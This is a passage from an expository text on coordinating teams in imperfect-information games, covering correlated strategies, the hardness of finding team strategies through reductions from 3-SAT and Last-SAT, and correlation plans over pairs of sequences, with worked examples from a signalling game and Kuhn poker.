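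With the shared coin, player 1 tells the truth and player 2 believes the message on heads, while player 1 lies and player 2 inverts the message on tails. When the message is 0, the coin must have landed heads if the bit is 0 and tails if the bit is 1, so player 2 guesses 0 with probability 1 in the first case and probability 0 in the second. A behavioural strategy cannot reproduce this, because both cases are in the same information set and player 2 must guess 0 with the same probability in each.

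As Carminati and colleagues note, the flow description is not valid for a player with imperfect recall. Giving each point its own flow constraint and ignoring the information set would allow a "strategy" in which player 1 always sends 0 and player 2 guesses the bit correctly every time. No joint plan does this, because player 2 cannot see the bit and must give the same answer whenever the message is the same.

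The other obvious fix, keeping a separate sequence-form vector for each teammate, is not enough. Each vector correctly describes one player, but the two together don't record how the players' choices are correlated. The table shows three ways for the team to randomise in the signalling game.

| How the team randomises | Truth, believe | Truth, invert | Lie, believe | Lie, invert | Guaranteed payoff |
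|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coin | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Separate coins | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | −½ |
| Shared coin, matched the wrong way | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | −1 |

In every row, player 1 sends each message with probability ½ whichever bit comes up, and player 2 guesses each bit with probability ½ after either message, so the individual vectors are identical. Yet player 2 is always right in the first row, right half the time in the second and never right in the third. The team can get any guarantee from −1 to 0 by mixing the first and third rows, without changing either vector.

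This is consistent with Kuhn's theorem, which still applies to each player separately. The theorem lets player 1 replace a distribution over plans with a behavioural strategy without changing the outcome, as long as the other players' random choices are independent of player 1's. A shared coin violates this condition because both players' choices depend on the same toss. If player 1 randomises move by move instead, the two players' choices are no longer correlated.

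So the team needs a description that records at least some combinations of its members' choices. Pairs of sequences, one from each teammate, are the natural next candidate, and a later section covers them.

### Teams and forgetful players

Carminati and colleagues show that a team corresponds exactly to a single forgetful player, and vice versa. Replacing a team with its coordinator only removes the teammates' names from the game. The coordinator's behavioural strategies are then the strategies the team can play when its members randomise independently.

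To go the other way, Carminati and colleagues start with any two-player zero-sum game in which players may forget, and give every information set to a different person. Each person acts at only one information set and so has perfect recall. The payoff is divided equally among a player's replacements so that the total stays the same. Merging each player's replacements back into one player recovers the original game. The construction requires that no play passes through the same information set twice, which they ensure by assuming that all points in an information set lie at the same depth.

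Applied to the coordinator in the signalling game, this procedure produces a team of four. One member acts if the bit is 0, one if the bit is 1, and one after each message. This team can guarantee 0 with a shared coin and −½ without one, just as the team of two can. What a team can guarantee therefore depends on which earlier moves and observations are unknown to whoever makes the next decision, not on how the coordinator's information sets are divided among people.

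The same test identifies teams that are easy to handle despite a huge number of joint plans. The last section's team of 30, from which chance picks one member to make a single choice, has about a billion joint plans. Only one teammate ever acts, so the coordinator has no earlier move to forget and has perfect recall. The sequence form describes all of this team's useful strategies with 61 numbers. A coordinator that does forget something can sometimes still play as if it had perfect recall, under a condition that *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* identifies as A-loss.

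Most card games are harder. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) applies the equivalence to bidding in bridge, where two partners bid in turn and neither sees the other's hand. Treated as one player, the partnership looks at one hand, makes a bid, forgets that hand and picks up the other.

### Learning over plans without listing them

A single player with perfect recall can even work with the full list of plans without writing it out. Farina and colleagues showed this in 2022 using kernelised multiplicative weights, a method for learning to play a game by playing it repeatedly.

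Ordinary multiplicative weights gives every option a weight and chooses each with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each option's weight by exp(−η × loss), where loss is what the player would have lost by choosing that option in that round and η sets the speed of learning. Options that do badly therefore become less likely to be chosen. The algorithm's regret, meaning its total loss minus that of the best fixed option in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game learn this way, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

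With pure plans as the options, player 3 in three-rank Kuhn poker would have to update 4,096 weights, and a player in a larger game would have far too many to store. But the loss of a plan is a sum of losses over the sequences that the plan plays, and the exponential of a sum is a product. If every plan starts with weight 1, the weight of plan p is therefore always

w(p) = Π b(s), over the sequences s that p plays,

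where b(s) is exp(−η × the total loss so far at s). Player 3 needs to store only 24 of these numbers, one for each non-empty sequence, to determine all 4,096 weights.

The player must still turn the weights into moves, which requires adding them up. Farina and colleagues do this with the recursion that counted plans in the last section, now with the weights put back in:

K(I) = Σ over actions a at I of ( b(Ia) × Π over I′ of K(I′) ),

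where I′ runs over the information sets that may come next after a. At I, the player chooses a with probability equal to its term in this sum divided by K(I). For player 3, no further decision follows any move, so each K(I) has just two terms. The total weight of all the plans is the product of 12 such sums. Multiplied out, it would have 4,096 terms, but there is no need to multiply it out. In any game with perfect recall, each round takes time proportional to the player's number of sequences, and the resulting play is exactly what ordinary multiplicative weights would produce from the full list.

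The number of plans also has little effect on the speed of learning. With N options and T rounds, regret grows roughly as √(T log N), so it depends only on the logarithm of the number of plans, even when that number is exponential. If A is the largest number of actions at any information set and a single plan plays at most M sequences, the bound for the new method grows as √(M T log A). The bounds for earlier methods that took linear time per round grew with M rather than √M. Farina and colleagues also study an "optimistic" version, which uses the previous round's losses to predict the next round's. In two-player zero-sum games, with suitable learning rates, the current strategies approach an equilibrium, as well as their averages.

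The method depends on two properties, only one of which carries over to teams. A joint plan's loss against a fixed adversary is still a sum over the endings the plan allows, so its weight is still a product of a modest number of factors. The recursion for the total, however, fails for teams. It handles the information sets in different branches separately and multiplies the results, which is correct for a single player with perfect recall because no decision appears in two branches. In the signalling game, player 2's answer to message 0 can matter whether the bit is 0 or 1. If player 1 sends 0 in both cases, player 2 must give the same answer in both, so the two branches cannot be summed separately.

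## Is the team's problem hard in itself, or only badly represented?

A problem with a huge number of possible answers can still be easy. Suppose 51 towns lie in a row, and two roads join each town to the next. There are 2^50 routes from the first town to the last, or about 10^15, but a driver can find the shortest by taking the shorter road at each step, which needs only 50 comparisons. Shortest-path algorithms handle less regular maps nearly as easily, also without listing the routes.

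Some team problems are just as easy. Chu and Halpern (2001) point out in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* that a team with no adversary and no chance moves, however many joint plans it has, only has to scan the endings of the tree for the highest payoff and play the moves that lead there. The sequence form and the recursion of the last section fail for teams in general, but a better method might exist. Ruling that out requires a proof that the problem itself is hard.

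### What NP-hardness means

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that meet this standard. For team games, the input is the written-out game tree and a number v, and the question is whether the team can guarantee a payoff of at least v.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. A standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true or false to the variables of a logical formula satisfies all of its clauses. Each clause lists three variables with a value for each, and an assignment satisfies the clause if it matches at least one of those values. Checking an assignment takes one pass through the formula,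 but n variables have 2^n assignments, and every known method takes exponential time on some formulas.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. If it also belongs to NP, it is NP-complete, as 3-SAT is. We can therefore prove that a new problem is NP-hard by translating 3-SAT into it in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, so an NP-hard problem might still have a fast algorithm. But that algorithm would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, which most researchers think is impossible.

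### Turning a formula into a game

Chu and Halpern translate 3-SAT into a game for two teammates who each move once. For a formula with m clauses and n variables, it goes as follows:

1. Chance picks a clause and one of the three variables in it. All 3m combinations are equally likely.
2. Player 1 sees the variable but not the clause, and declares the variable true or false.
3. Player 2 sees the clause, but neither the variable that chance picked nor player 1's answer, and names one of the clause's three variables.

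In the version that Carminati and colleagues use, the team gets 1 if player 2 names the variable that chance picked and player 1's value for it satisfies the clause. Otherwise it gets 0. (Chu and Halpern pay 3 for a win, which only changes the scale.)

A pure plan for player 1 gives a value to every variable, so it is a truth assignment. Suppose the team has settled on one. Whichever variable player 2 names in a clause, chance picked that variable with probability 1/3. If the assignment satisfies the clause, player 2 can name a variable whose value does so, and the team wins a third of the time. If the assignment doesn't satisfy the clause, the team always loses there. The team's best payoff with this assignment is therefore

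1/3 × (the share of clauses that the assignment satisfies).

The best value over all joint plans is 1/3 of the largest fraction of clauses that any assignment can satisfy, so it equals 1/3 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Chu and Halpern's example, with the variables renamed, has two clauses:

(x or not y or z) and (y or w or not x).

Suppose player 1 declares every variable true, and player 2 names x in the first clause and y in the second. The table shows what happens after each of the six chance moves.

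| Clause | Variable player 1 sees | Player 1's value | Player 2 names | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | x | true | x | 1 |
| first | y | true | x | 0 |
| first | z | true | x | 0 |
| second | y | true | y | 1 |
| second | w | true | y | 0 |
| second | x | true | y | 0 |

The team wins in two of the six cases, so its payoff is 1/3, the maximum possible. If player 1 instead made x true and the other variables false, the second clause would be false, and the team's best possible payoff would fall to 1/6.

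Three variables can form eight clauses that each contain all three, one for each choice of which variables to negate. No assignment satisfies the formula made of all eight clauses. Every assignment satisfies exactly seven of them, so the team's value is 7/24. Removing any one clause makes the formula satisfiable and raises the value to 1/3.

The translation is fast because the tree has only 27m + 1 nodes, even though the team has 2^n × 3^m joint plans. The eight-clause game has 217 nodes and 52,488 joint plans. An algorithm that found the team's value in time polynomial in the size of the tree would therefore decide 3-SAT in polynomial time. So finding the team's best strategy is NP-hard, however we represent its strategies.

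### Where the difficulty comes from

Small changes to what the players see make this game easy. If player 1 saw the clause too, player 1 could always choose the value that satisfies it, and the team would get 1/3 for any formula. If player 2 saw the variable that chance picked, player 2 would always name it, and player 1 could treat each variable separately, giving it whichever value satisfies more of the clauses that contain it. In the actual game, the best value for a variable x depends on which clauses player 2 relies on x to satisfy, which depends on the values of the other variables. Player 1 must give x the same value in every clause that contains it, and links of this kind also made the recursion in the last section fail.

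The game has no adversary, so the team gains nothing by randomising. The payoff from a lottery over joint plans is an average of the plans' payoffs, so it can't exceed the best of them. Finding even one best joint plan is therefore NP-hard, without any probabilities to compute.

This also affects games with an adversary. If the adversary's strategy is fixed and known, the adversary acts just like chance, so finding the team's best reply is NP-hard too. Proving a strategy optimal, which we saw was hard in twelve-rank Kuhn poker, means solving a problem of this kind, and no fast method for that exists in general unless P = NP.

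In a variant that Celli and Gatti use, the adversary, not chance, picks the clause. Player 1 sees the clause and names a variable in it, and player 2 sees only that variable and gives it a value. The team gets 1 if the value satisfies the clause. If the formula is satisfiable, the team can always win. If it isn't, the adversary can pick a clause uniformly at random, and the team fails with probability at least 1/m, where m is the number of clauses. Deciding whether the team can guarantee a payoff of 1 is therefore as hard as 3-SAT, even without chance moves.

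The problem also stays NP-complete when neither player ever considers more than three chance moves possible. In the game with chance moves, player 2 always considers three possible, one for each variable in the clause. Player 1 may consider more, because a variable can occur in many clauses. But Chu and Halpern note that a standard translation can rewrite any formula so that each variable occurs in at most three clauses, which limits player 1 to three chance moves as well.

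They left open the case where the limit is two, which Woeginger (2003) settled. It is easy when there are two players who each move once. The game can be drawn as a graph with a point for each thing that player 1 might see, a point for each thing that player 2 might see, and a line for each chance move, joining what the two players see after it. Every point has at most two lines, so the graph consists of separate chains and loops. The team can work along each chain, keeping only the best total so far for each action at the current point. For a loop, it can fix the action at one point, treat the rest as a chain, and repeat for each action at that point.

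### Settling for an approximate answer

The argument so far doesn't rule out quickly finding a nearly optimal strategy, which might be enough for a team. An unsatisfiable formula with m clauses may have an assignment that satisfies all but one, and its game is then worth only 1/(3m) less than that of a satisfiable formula. With a thousand clauses, a method accurate to 0.01 could not distinguish the two games.

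Carminati and colleagues close this gap with the PCP theorem, a result about proofs that a checker can test by reading only a few randomly chosen symbols. The theorem implies that a polynomial-time translation can turn satisfiable formulas into satisfiable ones, and unsatisfiable formulas into ones where every assignment fails at least a fixed share of the clauses, however long the formula is. The values of the games built from the two kinds of formula therefore differ by at least a constant, so even computing the value to within some fixed error is NP-hard.

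Johan Håstad's 2001 theorem gives a figure for the constant by showing that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those where no assignment satisfies appreciably more than 7/8 of the clauses. A random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations of values fails. Some assignment therefore satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses, and an algorithm can find one quickly by fixing the variables one at a time so that the expected number of satisfied clauses never falls.

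In Chu and Halpern's game, the value is 8/24 when the formula is satisfiable and about 7/24 when the formula is at Håstad's limit. Computing the value with an error smaller than 1/48 is therefore NP-hard. A team can easily secure 7/24 in any of these games, but unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee it any fixed payoff above 7/24 in every game where 8/24 is possible.

In deeper trees, even a rough approximation can be hard to find. Celli and Gatti let the adversary in their variant pick clauses uniformly at random, and replace every winning ending with a fresh copy of the game, so that the team has to win several rounds in a row. They show that with h rounds, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than (7/8)^h of the best reply's payoff, again unless P = NP. For ten rounds, this is about 26%. The number of rounds has to be fixed in advance, because the tree grows exponentially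 with it.

These proofs concern the worst case, and their games encode logical puzzles built to be difficult. Chu and Halpern were thinking of pilots from one airline choosing their own routes under Free Flight, a US air-traffic scheme. They thought their theorem left open whether such practical problems could feasibly be solved, since researchers had recently solved many large instances of other NP-complete problems. In Celli and Gatti's experiments, an exact solver found the team's best reply very quickly on every random game they tried. Real games may also be easier because teammates share much of their information. A later section measures this sharing using information complexity.

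### A team against one player

For a team facing a single adversary with perfect recall, deciding whether a TMECor's value is at least v is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. It is also in NP, because a "yes" answer always has a short proof, which is a list of joint plans with their probabilities. The list is short because, as we saw when counting plans, the team never needs more joint plans than the adversary has sequences. To check the proof, an algorithm fixes the team's strategy, finds the adversary's best reply, and confirms that the team still gets at least v. Finding the best reply is fast because the adversary has perfect recall. The decision problem is therefore NP-complete.

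Carminati and colleagues credit this result to Koller and Megiddo, who in 1992 studied the equivalent problem of a single player who forgets. Koller and Megiddo also showed that the problem is even harder when both players forget, which corresponds to a game between two teams.

### Two teams against each other

When the adversary is also a team, the short proof no longer works, because checking what the first team's list of joint plans guarantees requires finding the second team's best reply, which is itself NP-hard. Carminati and colleagues prove that this version is complete for the class Δ₂ᴾ, meaning that it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it.

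Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that an algorithm could solve in polynomial time if it had an oracle, an imaginary device that solves any NP problem in one step. The algorithm may query the oracle many times, and each query can depend on earlier answers. The class includes all of NP, and most researchers expect it to be larger. If P and NP were equal, a polynomial-time algorithm could replace the oracle, so Δ₂ᴾ would also equal P.

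To show that the problem is in Δ₂ᴾ, Carminati and colleagues describe a coordinated strategy by a vector with one entry for each ending of the tree. The entry is the total probability of the joint plans that allow that ending. Three-rank Kuhn poker has 78 endings, so 78 numbers replace the 729,000 probabilities of the joint plans. A vector x solves the problem if it meets two conditions:

- x is an average of the vectors of joint plans, so that the team can actually play it;
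- for every joint plan of the other team, x gives the first team an expected payoff of at least v.

Both conditions can be written as linear constraints, but there may be exponentially many. The ellipsoid method, a way of solving linear programs, works without listing them all. It starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, large enough to contain any solution, and tests the point at its centre. If the centre breaks a constraint, the method discards the part of the ellipsoid on the wrong side of that constraint and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. After polynomially many steps, it has either found a solution or shrunk the ellipsoid so far that no solution can exist.

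The method needs only a separation oracle, a procedure that takes a candidate x and either accepts it or returns a constraint that x violates. For the second condition, the procedure looks for the opposing joint plan that hurts the first team most. This search is an integer program (a linear program whose unknowns must be whole numbers), which an NP oracle can solve. For the first condition, Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver showed that a procedure for finding the best point of such a set under any linear objective can also be used to separate points from the set. The best point here is the best joint plan, and finding it is another integer program.

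The team's problem is hard in itself, assuming P does not equal NP. A coordinated strategy can be described by a short vector, with one number per ending, but it is hard to recognise which vectors the team can play. If an algorithm could always write those vectors' constraints as a linear program in polynomial time, possibly with some extra unknowns, then linear programming would solve Chu and Halpern's game in polynomial time and P would equal NP. Under the assumption that it does not, every exact representation of this kind must take more than polynomial time to build for some games.

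### Why two teams are as hard as Δ₂ᴾ

For the other half of the proof, Carminati and colleagues translate a problem called Last-SAT into a game between two teams. Each satisfying assignment of a formula can be written as a binary number, with a 1 for each true variable and a 0 for each false one. The problem is to decide whether the largest of these numbers ends in 1. If the satisfying assignments are 011 and 110, for example, the largest is 110 and the answer is no.

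An algorithm with an NP oracle can find the largest satisfying assignment one digit at a time. It first checks whether some satisfying assignment begins with 1. If so, it checks whether one begins with 11, and otherwise whether one begins with 01, and so on. Each check depends on the previous result, which is typical of Δ₂ᴾ. Mark Krentel proved in 1988 that Last-SAT is complete for this class.

In the game, each team has three members. Chance picks three variables, possibly with repeats, and gives the first to player 1 of both teams, the second to both player 2s and the third to both player 3s. All six players then declare their variables true or false, without seeing anybody else's variable or answer. The payoffs have four parts:

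- A team pays an enormous penalty if its members give different values to the same variable. All three must therefore answer from one assignment.
- A team pays a large penalty if its answers break a clause, so the assignment must satisfy the formula.
- A team earns a bonus when its player 1 declares a variable true. The bonus halves from each variable to the next, so an earlier variable is worth more than all the later ones together. The team with the larger binary number therefore comes out ahead.
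- The first team pays 1 if its player 1 declares the last variable false.

The second team can always copy the first team's strategy, which cancels the bonuses and leaves the first team with at most 0. To get exactly 0, the first team must play the largest satisfying assignment, and that assignment must end in 1. If the first team played a smaller one, the second team could play a larger one and collect more in bonuses. The value of the game is therefore 0 if the answer to Last-SAT is yes, and negative if it is no.

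Carminati and colleagues then remove chance from the game. Each team gets an extra member who secretly picks three numbers between 0 and n − 1. Adding the two teams' picks modulo n gives the positions of the three variables. If either team picks uniformly at random, the result is uniform whatever the other does. The problem is therefore Δ₂ᴾ-complete even with four players on each team and no chance moves.

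Shared randomness helps here. If the first team had to commit to one fixed joint plan, the question would be whether some plan of its own does well enough against every plan of the other team. Koller and Megiddo showed that this version is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that contains Δ₂ᴾ and is probably larger. The ellipsoid method doesn't apply to it, because an average of two fixed plans is not itself a fixed plan. (Teams that randomise but cannot share the draw face the same difficulty, as a later section explains.)

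### Games given by their rules

All these results give running time as a function of the size of the full game tree. People usually describe a game by its rules, which can be far shorter. The rules of bridge fit in a booklet, but there are about 5.4 × 10^28 ways to deal the cards, and the tree needs a separate branch for each. Even an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of that tree would be too slow to use.

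Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, treat games given as trees separately from games given by rules. They compare two kinds of game played on a logical formula. In the first, two players take turns setting variables, one to make the formula true and the other to make it false, and both see every move. Deciding who can win is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In the second, a team tries to make the formula true, but each member sees only some of the opponent's choices. Deciding whether the team can win is complete for NEXP, where even checking a proposed answer may take exponential time.

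The proposed answer is long because a teammate who sees k true-or-false choices needs a reply to each of the 2^k combinations. NEXP is provably larger than P, so this problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

Bernstein and colleagues proved a similar result in 2002 for decentralised control, where several agents, such as robots in a building, have a common payoff and act on a changing system. The input is a table of probabilities for how the system changes and what each agent observes. Each agent must choose its actions from its own observations alone. With two possible observations and two actions, an agent that acts ten times has 1,023 situations to prepare for, and therefore 2^1023 plans. Deciding whether the agents can reach a given expected payoff is NEXP-complete, even with two agents and a limited number of steps.

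Writing out the game tree leaves the team's problem unchanged but makes the input exponentially longer, and measured against that longer input the problem is back in NP. Replacing one well-informed player with a team makes the problem harder under either description. It goes from polynomial time to NP-complete with a written-out tree, and from PSPACE-complete to NEXP-complete in the formula games.

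## Can coordination be recorded by pairs of sequences instead of whole plans?

Von Stengel and Forges (2008), in *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, record coordination with one number for each pair of sequences, one sequence from each player. A separate sequence-form vector for each teammate would not record how their choices go together. They had players with different interests in mind, but the description works for any two players with perfect recall who share a random draw. Both the list of numbers and the list of constraints on them are short. In some games, the constraints describe exactly the strategies a team can play, and a linear program then finds the best one in polynomial time. In others, including poker games with private cards, the constraints can also admit vectors that no team could play.

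### One number for each pair

Let μ(p₁, p₂) be the probability that the team draws plan p₁ for player 1 and p₂ for player 2. For a sequence s₁ of player 1 and a sequence s₂ of player 2, define

ξ(s₁, s₂) = Σ μ(p₁, p₂),

where the sum runs over the joint plans in which p₁ prescribes every move in s₁ and p₂ prescribes every move in s₂. The vector of these numbers is the team's correlation plan. If one of the sequences is empty, the entry is the other player's ordinary sequence-form probability.

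The vector needs entries only for relevant pairs of sequences. Two information sets are connected if some path through the tree passes through both. A pair of sequences is relevant if their last moves belong to connected information sets, or if at least one of the sequences is empty. In Kuhn poker, for example, two teammates never both hold the King, so the vector has no entry for a move by player 1 and a move by player 2 when both are holding the King.

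In the signalling game of Carminati and colleagues, either bit that player 1 sees can lead to either message that player 2 hears, so every information set of player 1 is connected to every information set of player 2. Each player has five sequences, including the empty one, and all 25 pairs are relevant.

The correlation plan for the shared-coin strategy (truth and belief on heads, lying and inverting on tails) is:

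| Player 1 \ Player 2 | ∅ | Message 0: guess 0 | Message 0: guess 1 | Message 1: guess 0 | Message 1: guess 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Bit 0: send 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Bit 0: send 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Bit 1: send 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Bit 1: send 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

For example, sending 0 on bit 0 and guessing 0 after message 0 both belong to the heads plan, so their entry is ½. The entry for sending 0 on bit 0 and guessing 1 after message 0 is 0, because the first belongs to the heads plan and the second to the tails plan.

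The first row and first column are the two sequence-form vectors. Only the other 16 entries depend on whether and how the teammates share a coin. If they flipped separate coins, all 16 would be ¼. If they shared a coin but player 2 always guessed wrong, the 0s and ½s among the 16 would swap places.

### Why expected payoffs are linear

Play reaches an ending z only if chance and all three players make the moves that lead there. Write s₁(z), s₂(z) and s₃(z) for the players' sequences on the way to z, with player 3 as the adversary, and y for the adversary's sequence-form strategy. Let w(z) be the team's payoff at z times the probability of the chance moves on the way. The team's expected payoff is then

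Σ w(z) ξ(s₁(z), s₂(z)) y(s₃(z)), over all endings z.

The number ξ(s₁(z), s₂(z)) is the probability that the team's joint plan allows z. So if y is fixed, the payoff is a weighted sum of the entries of ξ, with no products of unknowns.

In the signalling game, only eight entries affect the payoff, because player 2 answers the message that player 1 sends. The table has ½ in each of the four entries where player 2 is right and 0 in each of the four where player 2 is wrong, so player 2 is always right.

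Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021), in *Connecting Optimal Ex-Ante Collusion in Teams to Extensive-Form Correlation*, put this formula into the linear program for a TMECor. The adversary's side of the program stays the same, but the entries of ξ replace the probabilities of the joint plans. In Kuhn poker with twelve ranks, this replaces 2.8 × 10^23 unknowns with 4,945. The program still needs constraints that limit ξ to vectors the team can play.

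### The consistency constraints

Every correlation plan satisfies the following conditions:

1. ξ(∅, ∅) = 1, and no entry is negative.
2. Σ ξ(Ia, s₂) = ξ(s(I), s₂), for every information set I of player 1 and every sequence s₂ relevant to it. The sum runs over the actions a at I, and s(I) is player 1's sequence leading to I.
3. The same equation holds with the players' roles exchanged.

These are the flow constraints of the sequence form, repeated for each relevant sequence of the other player. They hold because any plan of player 1 that leads towards I prescribes exactly one action at I. In each row of the table, the two entries for the same message add up to the row's first entry, and in each column, the two entries for the same bit add up to the column's top entry. The signalling game has 21 of these equations, and Kuhn poker with twelve ranks has 4,849.

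It is harder to tell whether every vector that satisfies the constraints comes from some coordinated strategy. A vector whose entries are all 0 or 1 does, because it represents a joint plan. Its first column gives a pure plan for player 1, its first row gives one for player 2, and the constraints force every other entry to be 1 if each plan makes the moves in its player's sequence and 0 otherwise.

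The vectors that satisfy the constraints, including those with fractions, form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. Every point in it is a weighted average of its corners. If every corner consists of zeros and ones, then every point is a weighted average of joint plans, and the team can play it by drawing one of those plans at random. A corner that contains a fraction cannot be an average of joint plans, because a corner is not an average of other points in the polytope. The constraints are therefore exact if and only if every corner consists of zeros and ones, as Farina and Sandholm (2020) conclude in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*.

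### Two players and no chance moves

Von Stengel and Forges proved that the constraints are exact in two-player games with perfect recall and no chance moves. The number of constraints is polynomial in the size of the tree.

We can see why by filling in the vector from the root. Suppose we know the entry ξ(s₁, s₂), and follow both sequences from the root. Without chance moves, play can take only one path, which either ends or reaches a first decision that the sequences do not cover, say at player 1's information set I. Any two connected information sets that come directly after s₁ and s₂ must include I, since play reaches I first. We can therefore divide ξ(s₁, s₂) among the actions at I in any proportions and continue from each action. We get the remaining entries by adding these numbers or dividing them further, and no two steps require different values for the same entry. At a corner of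 the polytope, each division gives the whole amount to one action, so every entry is 0 or 1.

The theorem does not apply directly to a team that faces an adversary, because the adversary is a third player. If the adversary makes a move that only one teammate sees, the teammates are in the same position as if chance had made it. This is why Celli and Gatti's satisfiability game, where the adversary picks the clause, is as hard to solve as 3-SAT even without chance moves.

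### When chance deals private cards

The constraints can fail even in a game with only four possible deals and no adversary. Chance gives each of two teammates a red or a black card, with all four combinations equally likely. Each player sees only their own card and raises the left or the right hand, without seeing what the other does. If both cards are black, the team wins 1 when the players raise different hands. Otherwise, it wins 1 when they raise the same hand.

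If both players always raise the left hand, they win on three of the four deals. No joint plan wins on all four. If a plan wins whenever there is a red card, the hand player 1 raises for red must match the hand player 2 raises for either colour, and vice versa. Both players then raise the same hand whatever their cards, so the team loses when both cards are black. Randomising cannot help without an adversary, so the team's best payoff is ¾.

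The following vector nevertheless satisfies every consistency constraint:

| Player 1 \ Player 2 | ∅ | Red: left | Red: right | Black: left | Black: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Red: left | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Red: right | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Black: left | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Black: right | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

In this table, the players' hands match with certainty on the three deals with a red card and differ with certainty on the fourth, so the team would win every time. The probabilities for each deal are valid on their own, and each player's probabilities are the same whatever card the other holds. But no joint plan wins on all four deals, so no distribution over joint plans can produce the table. A linear program with only the consistency constraints would give the team a value of 1 instead of ¾.

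We can fix this example by requiring the winning probabilities on the four deals to add up to at most 3, since every joint plan loses on at least one deal. Larger games may need exponentially many such constraints. Von Stengel and Forges showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-sized set of constraints can exactly describe the possible coordinated strategies in every game with chance moves, as the consistency constraints do for games without them.

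In Chu and Halpern's satisfiability game, player 1 gives a variable a value and player 2 names a variable in a clause. The consistency constraints can allow a payoff above the game's true value. Suppose that, under some vector, each variable is true with probability ½ and player 2 names each variable in a clause with probability ⅓. The constraints allow player 1's value to satisfy the clause whenever player 2 names the variable, because the satisfying value has probability ½ and only needs to coincide with the naming with probability ⅓. The payoff is then ⅓ for every formula, even an unsatisfiable one. For the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses, the true value is 7/24.

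The relaxed program still gives a useful upper bound on the team's value, because every real strategy satisfies its constraints. The bound can also happen to be exact, as it is in the signalling game. That game has the same pattern of connections as the card game, and the same kind of impossible vector satisfies its constraints. But if player 3 guesses at random, the team's payoff is the probability that player 2 is right, minus 1. The constraints keep that probability at or below 1, so the relaxed program gives the correct value of 0.

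### Triangle-free games

Farina and Sandholm found a condition, called triangle-freeness, that guarantees exactness and holds in many games with chance moves. It concerns two different information sets I₁ and I₂ of player 1 that directly follow the same sequence of player 1's moves, and two different information sets J₁ and J₂ of player 2 that directly follow the same sequence of player 2's moves. A game is triangle-free if no such choice of sets has I₁ connected to both J₁ and J₂, and I₂ connected to J₂.

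If we draw a line between each pair of connected information sets that come directly after two given sequences, the drawing for a triangle-free game consists of separate stars. Each star has a hub joined to one or more outer points, which have no other lines. We can fill in a correlation plan by dividing the known probability among the actions at the hub, then dividing each action's share among the actions at each outer point. Each outer point is joined to only one hub, so these divisions never conflict. As in games without chance moves, the corners then consist of zeros and ones, and the constraints are exact.

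In a two-player game without chance moves, there is at most one star for each pair of sequences, with its hub at the first decision that play reaches. Public chance moves, which both players see, can produce several stars, one for each outcome. Information sets that follow different outcomes are never connected, so the stars stay separate. Every two-player game whose chance moves are all public is therefore triangle-free.

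Some games with private chance moves are triangle-free too. In one of Farina and Sandholm's examples, player 1 sees a coin toss and chooses left or right, and player 2 then chooses left or right without seeing the coin or player 1's move. Player 2 has only one information set, which serves as the hub for both of player 1's. We have to divide the probabilities at the hub first, because if we started at player 1's two information sets, they could imply different probabilities for player 2's move. When player 2 sees player 1's move but not the coin, as in the signalling game, each player has two information sets and all of them are connected. The procedure fails because neither player can serve as the hub.

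A game can fail the condition and still have exact constraints. Suppose that chance never deals two black cards in the card game. The three remaining deals form the forbidden pattern, since player 1's red card can occur with either of player 2's cards and player 2's red card can occur with either of player 1's. The team can still play any vector that satisfies the constraints. It draws player 1's hand for red first, then player 2's two hands given that draw, and finally player 1's hand for black given player 2's hand for red, each with the probabilities that the vector gives. If chance can also deal two black cards, player 1's hand for black has to fit both of player 2's hands at once.

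Farina and colleagues apply the condition to teams using only the two members' information sets. If these are triangle-free, the consistency constraints are exact for the team, and solving one linear program of polynomial size gives a TMECor. They knew of no earlier such result for adversarial team games. An algorithm can check the condition in polynomial time by going through every choice of two information sets for each teammate.

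### How many pairs are relevant

Farina and colleagues compared the number of possible pairs of sequences with the number of relevant pairs in standard test games, with the first two players as the team. The table gives their ratios and the numbers of pairs they imply.

| Game | Sequences per player | Possible pairs | Relevant pairs | Possible ÷ relevant | Triangle-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
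| Kuhn poker, 3 ranks | 25 | 625 | 265 | 2.36 | no |
| Kuhn poker, 4 ranks | 33 | 1,089 | 497 | 2.19 | no |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 97 | 9,409 | 4,945 | 1.90 | no |
| Goofspiel, 3 ranks, limited information | 934 | 872,356 | about 12,400 | 70.59 | yes |
| Goofspiel, 3 ranks | 1,630 | 2.7 million | about 20,000 | 131.96 | yes |
| Liar's dice, 3 faces | 1,021 | 1.0 million | about 72,000 | 14.43 | no |
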